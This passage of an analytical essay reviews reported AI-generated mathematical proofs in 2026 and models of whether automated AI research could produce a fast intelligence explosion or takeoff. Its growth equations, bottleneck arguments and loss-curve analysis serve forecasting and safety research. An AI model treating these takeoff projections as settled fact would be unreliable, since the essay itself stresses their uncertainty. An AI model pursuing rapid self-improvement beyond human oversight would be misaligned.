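The algorithm for minimum spanning trees is a clearer case of an AI system supplying the ideas. The task is to find the cheapest set of links that connects everything in a network where each link has a cost. On 23 November three researchers published a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades. He quotes the researchers' statement that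 the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. The practical gain is tiny, because the running time of the best earlier method was already extremely close to proportional.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. One form of the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n never differs by much more than √n from the number we would expect if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others.

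The proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to show that a certain set of N points could not be too large. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every one of the points, and zero several times over, as x² is zero twice at x = 0. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero m times,

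N ≤ d / m

The more repeats, the tighter the limit. But checking for repeated zeros requires derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

By Alpöge's account, he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for doing so. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. It proposed using √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So a person set the direction, and Claude contributed at least some of the decisive ideas. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) released a separate proposed proof the same day by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI.

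Experts can't yet say how original the ideas are, because the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language. Rubinstein (2026) began a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. On 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. According to McBurnett, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37.

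### A strange new code

The best candidate for a new concept comes from a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Proofs in this area use codes that represent a proposed solution with so much repetition that checking a few symbols will probably expose a false one.

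Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the evening of its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, quotes her messages. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the long code and the short code that researchers already knew, and called it "alien craziness". She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help, and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

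A new code is a concept in the ordinary sense because it has a definition, nobody had thought of it before, and other people can use it. It is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only rearrange what they have read. But Moshkovitz was giving a first impression, and the code has so far served only the purpose the model built it for. If researchers start using it on other problems, it will look much more like a contribution to theory.

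### Proofs without understanding

Many mathematicians are unhappy with these results even though they accept that the proofs are correct. In September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and say that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm the field. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao argues that after someone proves and checks a result, others still have to explain it, absorb it and fit it into the textbooks. He considers that last stage, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable part of the process.

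De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. Cohn (2026) complains in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that models often produce "math slop", full of needless calculations, but he allows that it may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas".

Human proofs are often hard to follow too. Lance Fortnow recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a new graduate student he checked every step of a difficult manuscript and still could not explain the intuition behind it to his adviser. He understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof. He expects people, perhaps with AI, to find simpler versions of the new proofs as well.

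Aaronson's posts show how routine the results have become. He wrote about the spanning tree algorithm almost as an afterthought, below the news that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved another famous conjecture on the same day. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says the proof did not surprise his nine-year-old son. He also expects mathematicians to need years to work out its ideas for themselves.

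This lack of understanding matters less for AI progress than for mathematics. Companies train transformers even though they can't explain most of what the finished networks do, and they would use a better architecture that they understood just as poorly. Cohn would reply that people who don't understand an answer can't work out what to ask next. That would slow down research if people choose the questions, but perhaps not if AI systems do.

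### Solving problems and building theories

Mathematicians solve problems that somebody else has already stated precisely, but they also build theories, which means finding definitions and methods that make many questions easier or let people ask new ones. Before doing either, they have to decide what is worth working on. Tao considers building theories at least as important as solving problems, and Daniel Litt, another of the nine who discussed the Erdős result, says many mathematicians in his field work on programmes rather than individual problems.

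Nearly all of AI's successes in mathematics are solutions to problems that had already been posed. Litt observed in May that the best autonomous work had come from going through whole lists of open problems and solving some of them. Models can also solve problems whose answers they cannot have looked up. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the ten, at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

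Some problems that seem to need a new theory can be solved without one. The other conjecture Aaronson reported, VP ≠ VNP, is that no efficient procedure built from additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent. Researchers had developed an ambitious programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to attack a closely related question, but neither company's proof uses it. Aaronson says both proofs seem to combine diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book", with a difficult new compression step.

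Tao points out that AI systems learned mathematics from theories that people had refined over centuries. Nobody has yet shown that a model could develop a comparable theory on its own. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

The transformer was closer to a solution than to a theory. Translation was an established problem with an established score, and the team only had to beat it. By Gowers's measure, the list of hints needed to reach the transformer also looks short: keep attention, remove recurrence, and mark the position of each word. OpenAI's model took a similar step when it went beyond the single number system Erdős had used and continued along a path that experts had found unpromising. In Boden's terms, that is arguably a small transformation of the space. AI can therefore probably have ideas about as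 big as the transformer when somebody has posed the problem. But nobody has stated the problems that a new paradigm might solve, such as continual learning, as precisely as Erdős stated his.

### Checking a proof and testing an architecture

Mathematics also gives much better feedback. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had verified the Riemann proof with several programs by the day after its release. Lean can also show an agent which step of a proof has failed. Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had been retracted, although several without one had.

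No program can check an architecture the way a proof checker checks a proof, and an architecture's value at scale may become clear only years later. Suppose one idea in 10,000 would beat the transformer at scale, and a small experiment passes 90% of such ideas and 1% of the others. Of 10,000 ideas tested, about one good one and 100 bad ones would pass, so a large training run on any one of them would have roughly a 1% chance of success. A proof checker passes practically no bad proofs, so an AI system can make a million attempts and keep the one that works.

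However, machine learning experiments can take very little compute, so researchers can run more than one kind. A second, independent test as accurate as the first would cut the 100 bad ideas to about one. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM was measurable even in small networks, so training each candidate at several small sizes might serve as that second test. The optimiser Muon also came from work on a small model. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics. Tests on small networks would not be fully independent, though, and a design that works only in large networks would fail all of them.

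## If AGI needs a new paradigm, will takeoff be slower?

Some people think that if AGI needs a new paradigm, as sceptics claim, takeoff will come later and go more slowly. Others think the paradigm could arrive soon enough to make little difference, and Byrnes thinks a new paradigm would make takeoff more sudden. To compare these views, it helps to start with what would happen if AI did all the research.

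### Research that speeds up research

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. When A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let R be the research effort that goes into raising A. A standard equation from the economics of innovation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, says that

dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

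The left side is the speed at which A improves. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1 and R stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time, meaning ideas get harder to find.

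While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips C, then R = C·A, and the growth rate becomes

(dA/dt) / A = C^λ · A^(λ + φ − 1)

This rises as A rises if λ + φ is greater than 1, or equivalently if

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

The number r is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that when r is above 1, software efficiency in the model becomes infinite after a finite time. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the model's equation must stop applying at some point. When r is below 1, AI still improves itself, but each round of progress takes longer than the last.

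An r slightly above 1 does not produce a fast takeoff by itself. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take seven and a half years, compared with ten years if every doubling took a year. With φ = 0.8, r is 3 and ten doublings take just under four years. The length of the first doubling also matters, and it could be short if automation greatly increased research effort.

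### What r might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress after AI takes over AI research. It assumes that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more computing power, then holds computing power constant. Its estimate of r comes from computer vision. Another Forethought study, which compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research inputs grew, put r between 1 and 4.

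*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates from several groups, including two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. It also includes Tadepalli's own estimate, which is based mainly on the fall in computing power needed to run a model at a given level of performance.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
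|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The chess estimate rests on the best data. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program, so Epoch AI could compare the number of tests with the resulting gains. In four other areas of software, including computer vision, Epoch AI's median estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate. Only one range in the table excludes 1, so the data don't establish whether AI research would speed up or slow down if it were driven only by its own progress.

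### Ideas need chips to test them

Even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for experiments to run. Suppose research effort depends on the computing power available for experiments, K, and on the amount of thinking, L:

R = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

If K is fixed, eight times as much thinking only doubles R. The effective r then falls to a third, so an estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.4 and 1.89 becomes 0.63. Ho and Whitfill reach a similar conclusion and suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to find out how much the limit matters.

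*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used existing data to estimate how far thinking can replace computing power in AI research. In the baseline model, it could largely do so. In a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could hardly do so at all, so extra AI researchers would add very little without extra chips. The data were too limited to show which version is right.

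Companies would probably respond to a shortage of chips by changing what they work on. Eli Lifland, who helped build a forecasting model discussed below, expects companies with unlimited AI labour to move towards research that needs more thought and fewer large experiments. This shift would help them develop a new theory of learning, but they would still need large experiments to test whether it worked at scale.

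### One step at human speed

All of these calculations assume that AI can do every part of the research, which the sceptical argument denies. Let s be the share of research time that AI cannot speed up, and let the rest run k times faster. By Amdahl's law,

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If k is 100, a human share of 10% gives a speed-up of about 9, and a share of 30% gives about 3.3. With a 30% share, raising k from 100 to a million barely changes the speed-up. The size of the human share then matters much more than how good AI is at everything else, and nobody knows how large a share paradigm-level ideas take up.

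Tadepalli's model asks how far more of one kind of work can make up for too little of another. The usual growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. However much AI labour there is, total research effort cannot exceed

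L · s^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the total effort of human researchers, s is the share of tasks that only they can do, and σ measures how well one kind of work can replace another. If σ is 0, no replacement is possible, and a human share of 10% limits the gain to tenfold, as in the simpler formula. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, the limit is about 370-fold. For a human share of 30%, the limit is 3.3-fold when σ is 0 and about 22-fold when σ is 0.61.

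In ordinary research, σ is probably well above 0, since someone who can run a hundred trials can manage with worse hunches than someone who can run only one. If AGI depends on an idea that no amount of testing would reveal, a value near 0 is more appropriate. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for breakthroughs least like the transformer, whose final design came out of a great deal of rapid testing.

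In Tadepalli's model, research keeps accelerating only if the share of human-only tasks also keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli estimated how fast it shrinks from METR's time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

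On these figures, the human share is shrinking about three and a half times as fast as necessary, and slow gains in efficiency are the more likely obstacle. Research kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. A sceptic can also object that the calculation sorts tasks only by length. A person may take one minute to have an insight that an AI able to work alone for a month will not necessarily have.

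### How an insight arrives

The bottleneck formula treats insight as work that takes a certain amount of time, like waiting for a delivery. But it may be closer to a chance event that becomes more likely as people run more experiments. Suppose a fraction f of today's chance of an insight comes from experiments, and the rest comes from people thinking without them. If AI multiplies the number of experiments by m, insights arrive faster by a factor of

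1 − f + f·m

Suppose paradigm-level ideas currently arrive once every nine years on average, experiments account for a fifth of the chance of finding one, and AI makes a hundred times as many experiments possible. Ideas would then arrive 20.8 times as often, cutting the average wait to about five months. The bottleneck formula, by contrast, allows an overall gain of at most 25% if only a fifth of the work can be sped up. It assumes that every part of the work has to be finished, whereas in a random search an idea can come from either experiments or other work.

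The example assumes that the extra experiments are as varied as today's. Kanke's study, in which four models all proposed the same check first, suggests they might not be. If a hundred times as many experiments contain only ten times as many different ideas, the average wait is a little over three years. If people have to think of the new framework before anyone can design a relevant experiment, f is zero for that idea, so more experiments don't help.

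Once an idea is found, someone still has to recognise that it is promising and test whether it works at scale in a large training run. If those steps take a year, the total wait in the example falls from ten years to about 17 months. The random-arrival model seems better suited to the search, and the bottleneck formula to the steps that follow. A need for new ideas could therefore cause a delay of a year or two even if AI became very good at looking for them.

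### Research taste as a number

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes a different approach to the conceptual part of research. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon far surpasses people. The newer model first estimates when AI will take over all coding at a leading laboratory, and then when AI's research taste will match the best human researcher's. From that point, it assumes human researchers are obsolete and simulates the takeoff.

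The model measures taste by how much a researcher gets out of each experiment. Computing power limits the number of experiments, so after a certain point faster coding adds little, while choosing better experiments still helps. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling in the speed of research takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The project calls this a taste-only singularity.

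Whether each doubling takes less time than the last depends on three estimates: how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones, how fast AI's research taste improves, and how fast ideas become harder to find. Doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, but in the median case each takes 20% longer than the one before. The full model also includes growing computing power, so it can produce a fast takeoff without this speedup. With Lifland's settings, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. After allowing for things the model leaves out, he puts the chances at 30% and 60%.

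This model does not treat paradigm-level ideas separately. It assumes that AI's taste rises smoothly and that once it passes the best human's, AI can do whatever that person could. The project based its estimate of how fast taste would rise on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Someone who thinks that choosing a good next experiment and seeing the need for a new framework are different abilities would reject that estimate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) mentions a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. That is evidence of taste only for ideas that can be tested on existing benchmarks.

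The forecasts are also sensitive to one number, which describes whether each further doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this number is hard to measure and can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't separate taste from engineering, so it makes no prediction about takeoff.

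Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Futures Model, expects AI research to speed up first and the new paradigm to follow soon afterwards, the reverse of the order the sceptics expect. He agrees that current systems may fall well short of people at continual learning and at learning from little data. But he doubts that AI needs either ability to automate most AI research, because pooled experience, written notes and regular retraining might be enough.

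Byrnes disagrees about the updates. In a discussion below *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he argued that a model trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes, make more mistakes because of them, and get worse in the long run. A commenter replied that agents could check their work with experiments and human reviewers before anyone trained a model on it. That seems right for questions an experiment can answer, but much less certain for a half-formed theory that nobody knows how to test yet.

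### How long could the wait be?

Scott Alexander's estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* doesn't require AI to find the new paradigm. Lindy's law, which he relies on, follows from assuming that we have no idea how far through its life the present paradigm is. Let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the paradigm is T years old, the time it has left is

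t = T · (1 − u) / u

The remaining wait is less than T/3 whenever u is above three quarters, which has a 25% chance. Alexander uses this to get his figures of three years for a transformer-sized advance and five years for one the size of deep learning. He notes that many people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take about as long.

The same calculation gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 3T, which is 27 years for the next transformer and 48 for the next deep learning. The median wait is T, so by Alexander's rule, needing a new paradigm would probably delay AGI by years compared with those forecasts. He is right that nobody can count on the delay, since there is a one-in-four chance of avoiding it, but that chance doesn't make the likely delay small.

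The estimate also depends heavily on which past advance it counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the first neural networks in the 1950s to models that reason at length before they answer, which he dates to 2024. If the missing idea is only as big as that last one, there is a 25% chance of finding it within eight months. If it is as big as the multilayer perceptron, which he dates to 1967, there is a 25% chance of finding it within about 20 years. Researchers can't agree on what is missing, so they can hardly know how big it is.

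Alexander considers whether new paradigms are getting harder to find because people have already found the easy ones. He replies that growing fields add researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant, and that AI has added them unusually fast. He therefore expects a shorter wait than Lindy's law suggests, especially once AI systems join the search. But whether AI systems can help with this search is the point in dispute. He also thinks leading laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If so, most of the added researchers are not looking for one.

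He expects little delay between the discovery and its full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He predicts that if language models stopped improving, laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had. Such a short delay is plausible if the new design suits today's chips as well as the transformer does, but less plausible if it has the drawbacks of a recurrent network. Laboratories would also have to pick the right alternative, and many designs that pass small tests later fail.

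### A new idea meets old data centres

Existing hardware could also make the change abrupt. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that training and running AGI as capable and as fast as a person will each take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. He reasons from the human brain, whose learning method has to be simple enough for a fairly small genome to describe. People with that same brain design went from hunting and gathering to building rockets. He thinks researchers have not yet found a comparably simple method for machines.

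If he is right, a company with 100,000 such chips could run something like 100,000 human-level researchers soon after somebody found the method. A in the growth equation would jump, and so would research effort, because R = C·A. If r were below 1, the jump would still happen, and progress would then gradually slow from a much higher level. A long wait would make the jump bigger, because companies would keep building data centres in the meantime. Kokotajlo similarly suspects that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, partly because the first methods to succeed would waste a lot of computing power and leave plenty of room for improvement.

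A reader of the essay gave a reason to expect such a method fairly soon. Training with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, a billion dollars pays for 5,000 attempts. Until recently, hardly anyone could afford many experiments at that scale, so nobody having found the method by then is weaker evidence against it than it might seem.

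Still, extremely valuable technologies rarely stay hidden for years and then appear all at once. Byrnes concedes this but offers a few exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. A partly working version of the new method would presumably be useful, and attract money and imitators before the full version arrived. Another reader pointed out that several recent architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most of the gains come from scale. The reply was that these designs may share a limitation because they all belong to the same paradigm.

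The transformer's rise was fairly gradual, since its advantage became very large only as companies built bigger models. With today's data centres, companies could scale up a new method in months instead of years, but its first results might still look unremarkable. Takeoff would be as sudden as Byrnes expects only if the new method were far more efficient from the start, and his comparison with the brain is the main evidence that such a method exists.

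Language models have also improved more than Byrnes's general picture suggested. In an interview in early 2026, he withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau", since chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He now says that they will never match a human brain in some respects. He admitted that their current abilities would probably have surprised him, although he had not made a firm prediction.

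### Fast progress on whatever has a score

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason to expect a slow takeoff even if AI can invent architectures. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that a data centre cut off from the world offers little practice at most things. On this view, automated researchers would improve test scores very quickly, but the resulting models would perform disappointingly outside the laboratory. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

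Reed thinks programming is a misleading example because its written record is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions of the work and advice about it. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary without any games. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding benchmark.

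Reed considers three ways around the problem. First, a better learning method could get more out of each example, but that doesn't help when there are no examples. Second, a company could simulate the missing experience, but its AI would need criteria for success before it could build the simulation. Some information, such as which of two products customers will prefer, also doesn't exist until people act. Third, the laboratory could invent an AI that learns on the job, but Reed argues that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell which learning method was best.

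His last answer bears on continual learning, which a new paradigm may have to provide. If he is right, automated research might make fast progress on pretraining loss and coding but slow progress on the ability that matters most.

Byrnes, by contrast, expects a real AGI to learn a job as a person does, by starting work and learning along the way. He says that people who expect AGI to come from language models imagine a separate research project for each job. To run a restaurant, for example, an AI company would collect emails from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant. An AGI that learned on the job would still need experience, but a million copies that shared what they learned would gain over 19,000 years of it in their first week. They would still have to wait for some things to happen, such as a drug trial or an election.

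Reed's argument is more convincing about the world outside AI companies than about AI research. Much of AI research is writing code and measuring results, so it could accelerate without wide deployment. Companies also already deploy their models widely, so automated researchers would probably not be cut off from real problems for long. His essay gives a good reason to expect very uneven progress, but a weaker one to expect slow progress overall.

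### Why new evidence changes few minds

Toner and colleagues describe several ways automated research could unfold that fit these arguments. In an "explosion", AI overcomes each bottleneck and progress keeps accelerating, which corresponds to an r above 1. In a "fizzle", AI takes over more of the work, but the gains are too small to drive the next round. In the "expanding pie", progress may be rapid, but researchers keep finding that it requires some new contribution only people can make. This is the version of the sceptical argument in which takeoff would be slower after the first breakthrough as well as before it.

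The workshop's participants found it hard to name in advance results that would decide between these views. For example, AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear. When AI automates a new task, those who expect fast progress think it will help automate the next, while those who expect slow progress suspect that the task was unusually easy to describe and check.

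The proofs of 2026 fit this pattern. They refute the claim that AI cannot have original ideas in mathematics, but someone who thinks paradigm-level ideas are different can reply that every proof could be checked. The most relevant evidence may also arrive late. Toner and colleagues describe a ladder of research tasks, from engineering up to setting a direction, and warn that there may be little data on the top rungs until shortly before full automation.

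Better measurement would still help people who already agree on a model. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether research keeps accelerating. Research kept accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. But Byrnes thinks a new method could bring a sudden takeoff without any such feedback, so a low measured rate would give him little reason to change his mind. Kokotajlo makes a similar point in his forecast with Lifland, writing that disputes over how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about the numbers that go into the models.

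## Is AI already speeding up AI progress, and are new ideas the reason?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. Anthropic published the pretraining loss of its own models on 4 December. AI companies usually keep this data private. It is good evidence of whether pretraining is improving faster than before, but the cause of any speedup is much harder to work out. Of the possible causes, only ideas contributed by AI would challenge the sceptics' view.

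### OpenAI's loss curve

These figures come from a post by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of OpenAI code, which had been kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). If a model gave every correct token the same probability, that probability would be 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 48% at a loss of 0.732.

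At METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

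Two straight lines make the history look smoother than it was. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, barely changed through GPT-5.2, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, it fell by about 0.065 a year on average, and since February it has fallen at about two and a half times that rate. The speed-up is still clear, but the factor of seven is so large partly because OpenAI's pretraining improved little between 2023 and 2025.

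### Four explanations

People have proposed four main explanations for the faster fall, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | No break when loss is plotted against computing power | The computing power used to train each model |
| Human research that arrived late | A burst, then slower progress once the backlog runs out | Dates when researchers proposed each method; the loss of models trained in 2027 |
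| A measurement artefact | No break on other texts | Loss per byte on several new sets of text |
| Ideas from AI | Lower loss for the same computing power, with gains that continue or grow | Records of who proposed each method; training runs with and without AI's ideas |

More computing power is almost certainly part of the answer. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark, who called Astra the company's largest training run. But when computing power grows at a steady rate, a standard scaling law implies that the loss falls by less each year. A speed-up therefore requires either much faster growth or a sudden jump. To lower the loss from L₁ to L₂ by scale alone, a company must multiply its computing power by

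[(L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E)]^(1/α)

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. Suppose α is 0.093, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small transformers on other text. Cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.75 would take about 7 times the computing power if E were zero, and about 160 times if E were 0.5. A 7-fold increase is an ordinary scale-up, but a 160-fold increase is far more than any company could add in a year. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the real value of E.

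GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, gives a rough idea of what size can do. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which appeared about a year later, so some of the improvement in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger model. Raschka asked for a version of OpenAI's chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. That chart would help more than any other single data release to separate the effects of scale from those of better methods.

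gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, combines scale with human research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By many accounts, OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. When it finally solved the problem, it could apply all the accumulated ideas and use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another very large training run. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that a more exciting one has to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out.

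This explanation accounts for the flat years as well as the steep one. It also fits OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, which credits the model to "years of research and big bets". But it relies on an executive's description and on outsiders' accounts of failed training runs. A backlog can also be used up only once, so if the loss is still falling this fast at the end of 2027, gw's explanation will look much weaker.

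Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model gives two successive tokens a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69 per token. If a new tokenizer joined them into one token, an equally good model would give that token a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 1.39. If the new tokens are longer and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would have hidden some of the progress before 2025 and made the later fall look steeper by comparison, but it could not have caused a fall that began in 2026.

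The choice of code as the test text could matter more. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. More code would improve predictions of code without necessarily helping with anything else. Anthropic's curve is a partial check, because it uses different data. According to Techkoll, METR says Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That makes it unlikely that the speed-up is purely an artefact of the test text, and also supports gw's view that OpenAI had some catching up to do.

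The timing counts against the fourth explanation, ideas from AI, for the early part of the fall. OpenAI must have settled the design of its early 2026 models months before their release, when its agents could do much less than they can now. Even in March, these agents failed at most of the longer tasks that researchers gave them. AI's ideas are a more plausible cause of the later part of the fall, up to GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model.

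### Why other measures show no break

If pretraining suddenly got much better, we would expect test scores to rise faster too. But the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, shows no break in its trend in early 2026. Neither does METR's own index, the MCI, which is one of the measures used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

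Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model can do well on a benchmark because of good pretraining or because it uses extra output well, for instance by reasoning in writing before it answers. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so either improvement raises the score. The balance between the two kinds of progress has changed over time at OpenAI.

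The history fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's ECI scores but hardly changed its loss. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining may have become the main source of progress as gains from reasoning slowed.

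METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. One could test it by making every model answer immediately. If the hypothesis is right, scores on this test should have started to rise faster in early 2026. In a related study published on 10 November, OpenAI found that as models' loss fell, they got better at complex reasoning without writing out their steps.

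A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast. The field as a whole did not speed up in early 2026, according to the broader indices.

### Anthropic's faster progress

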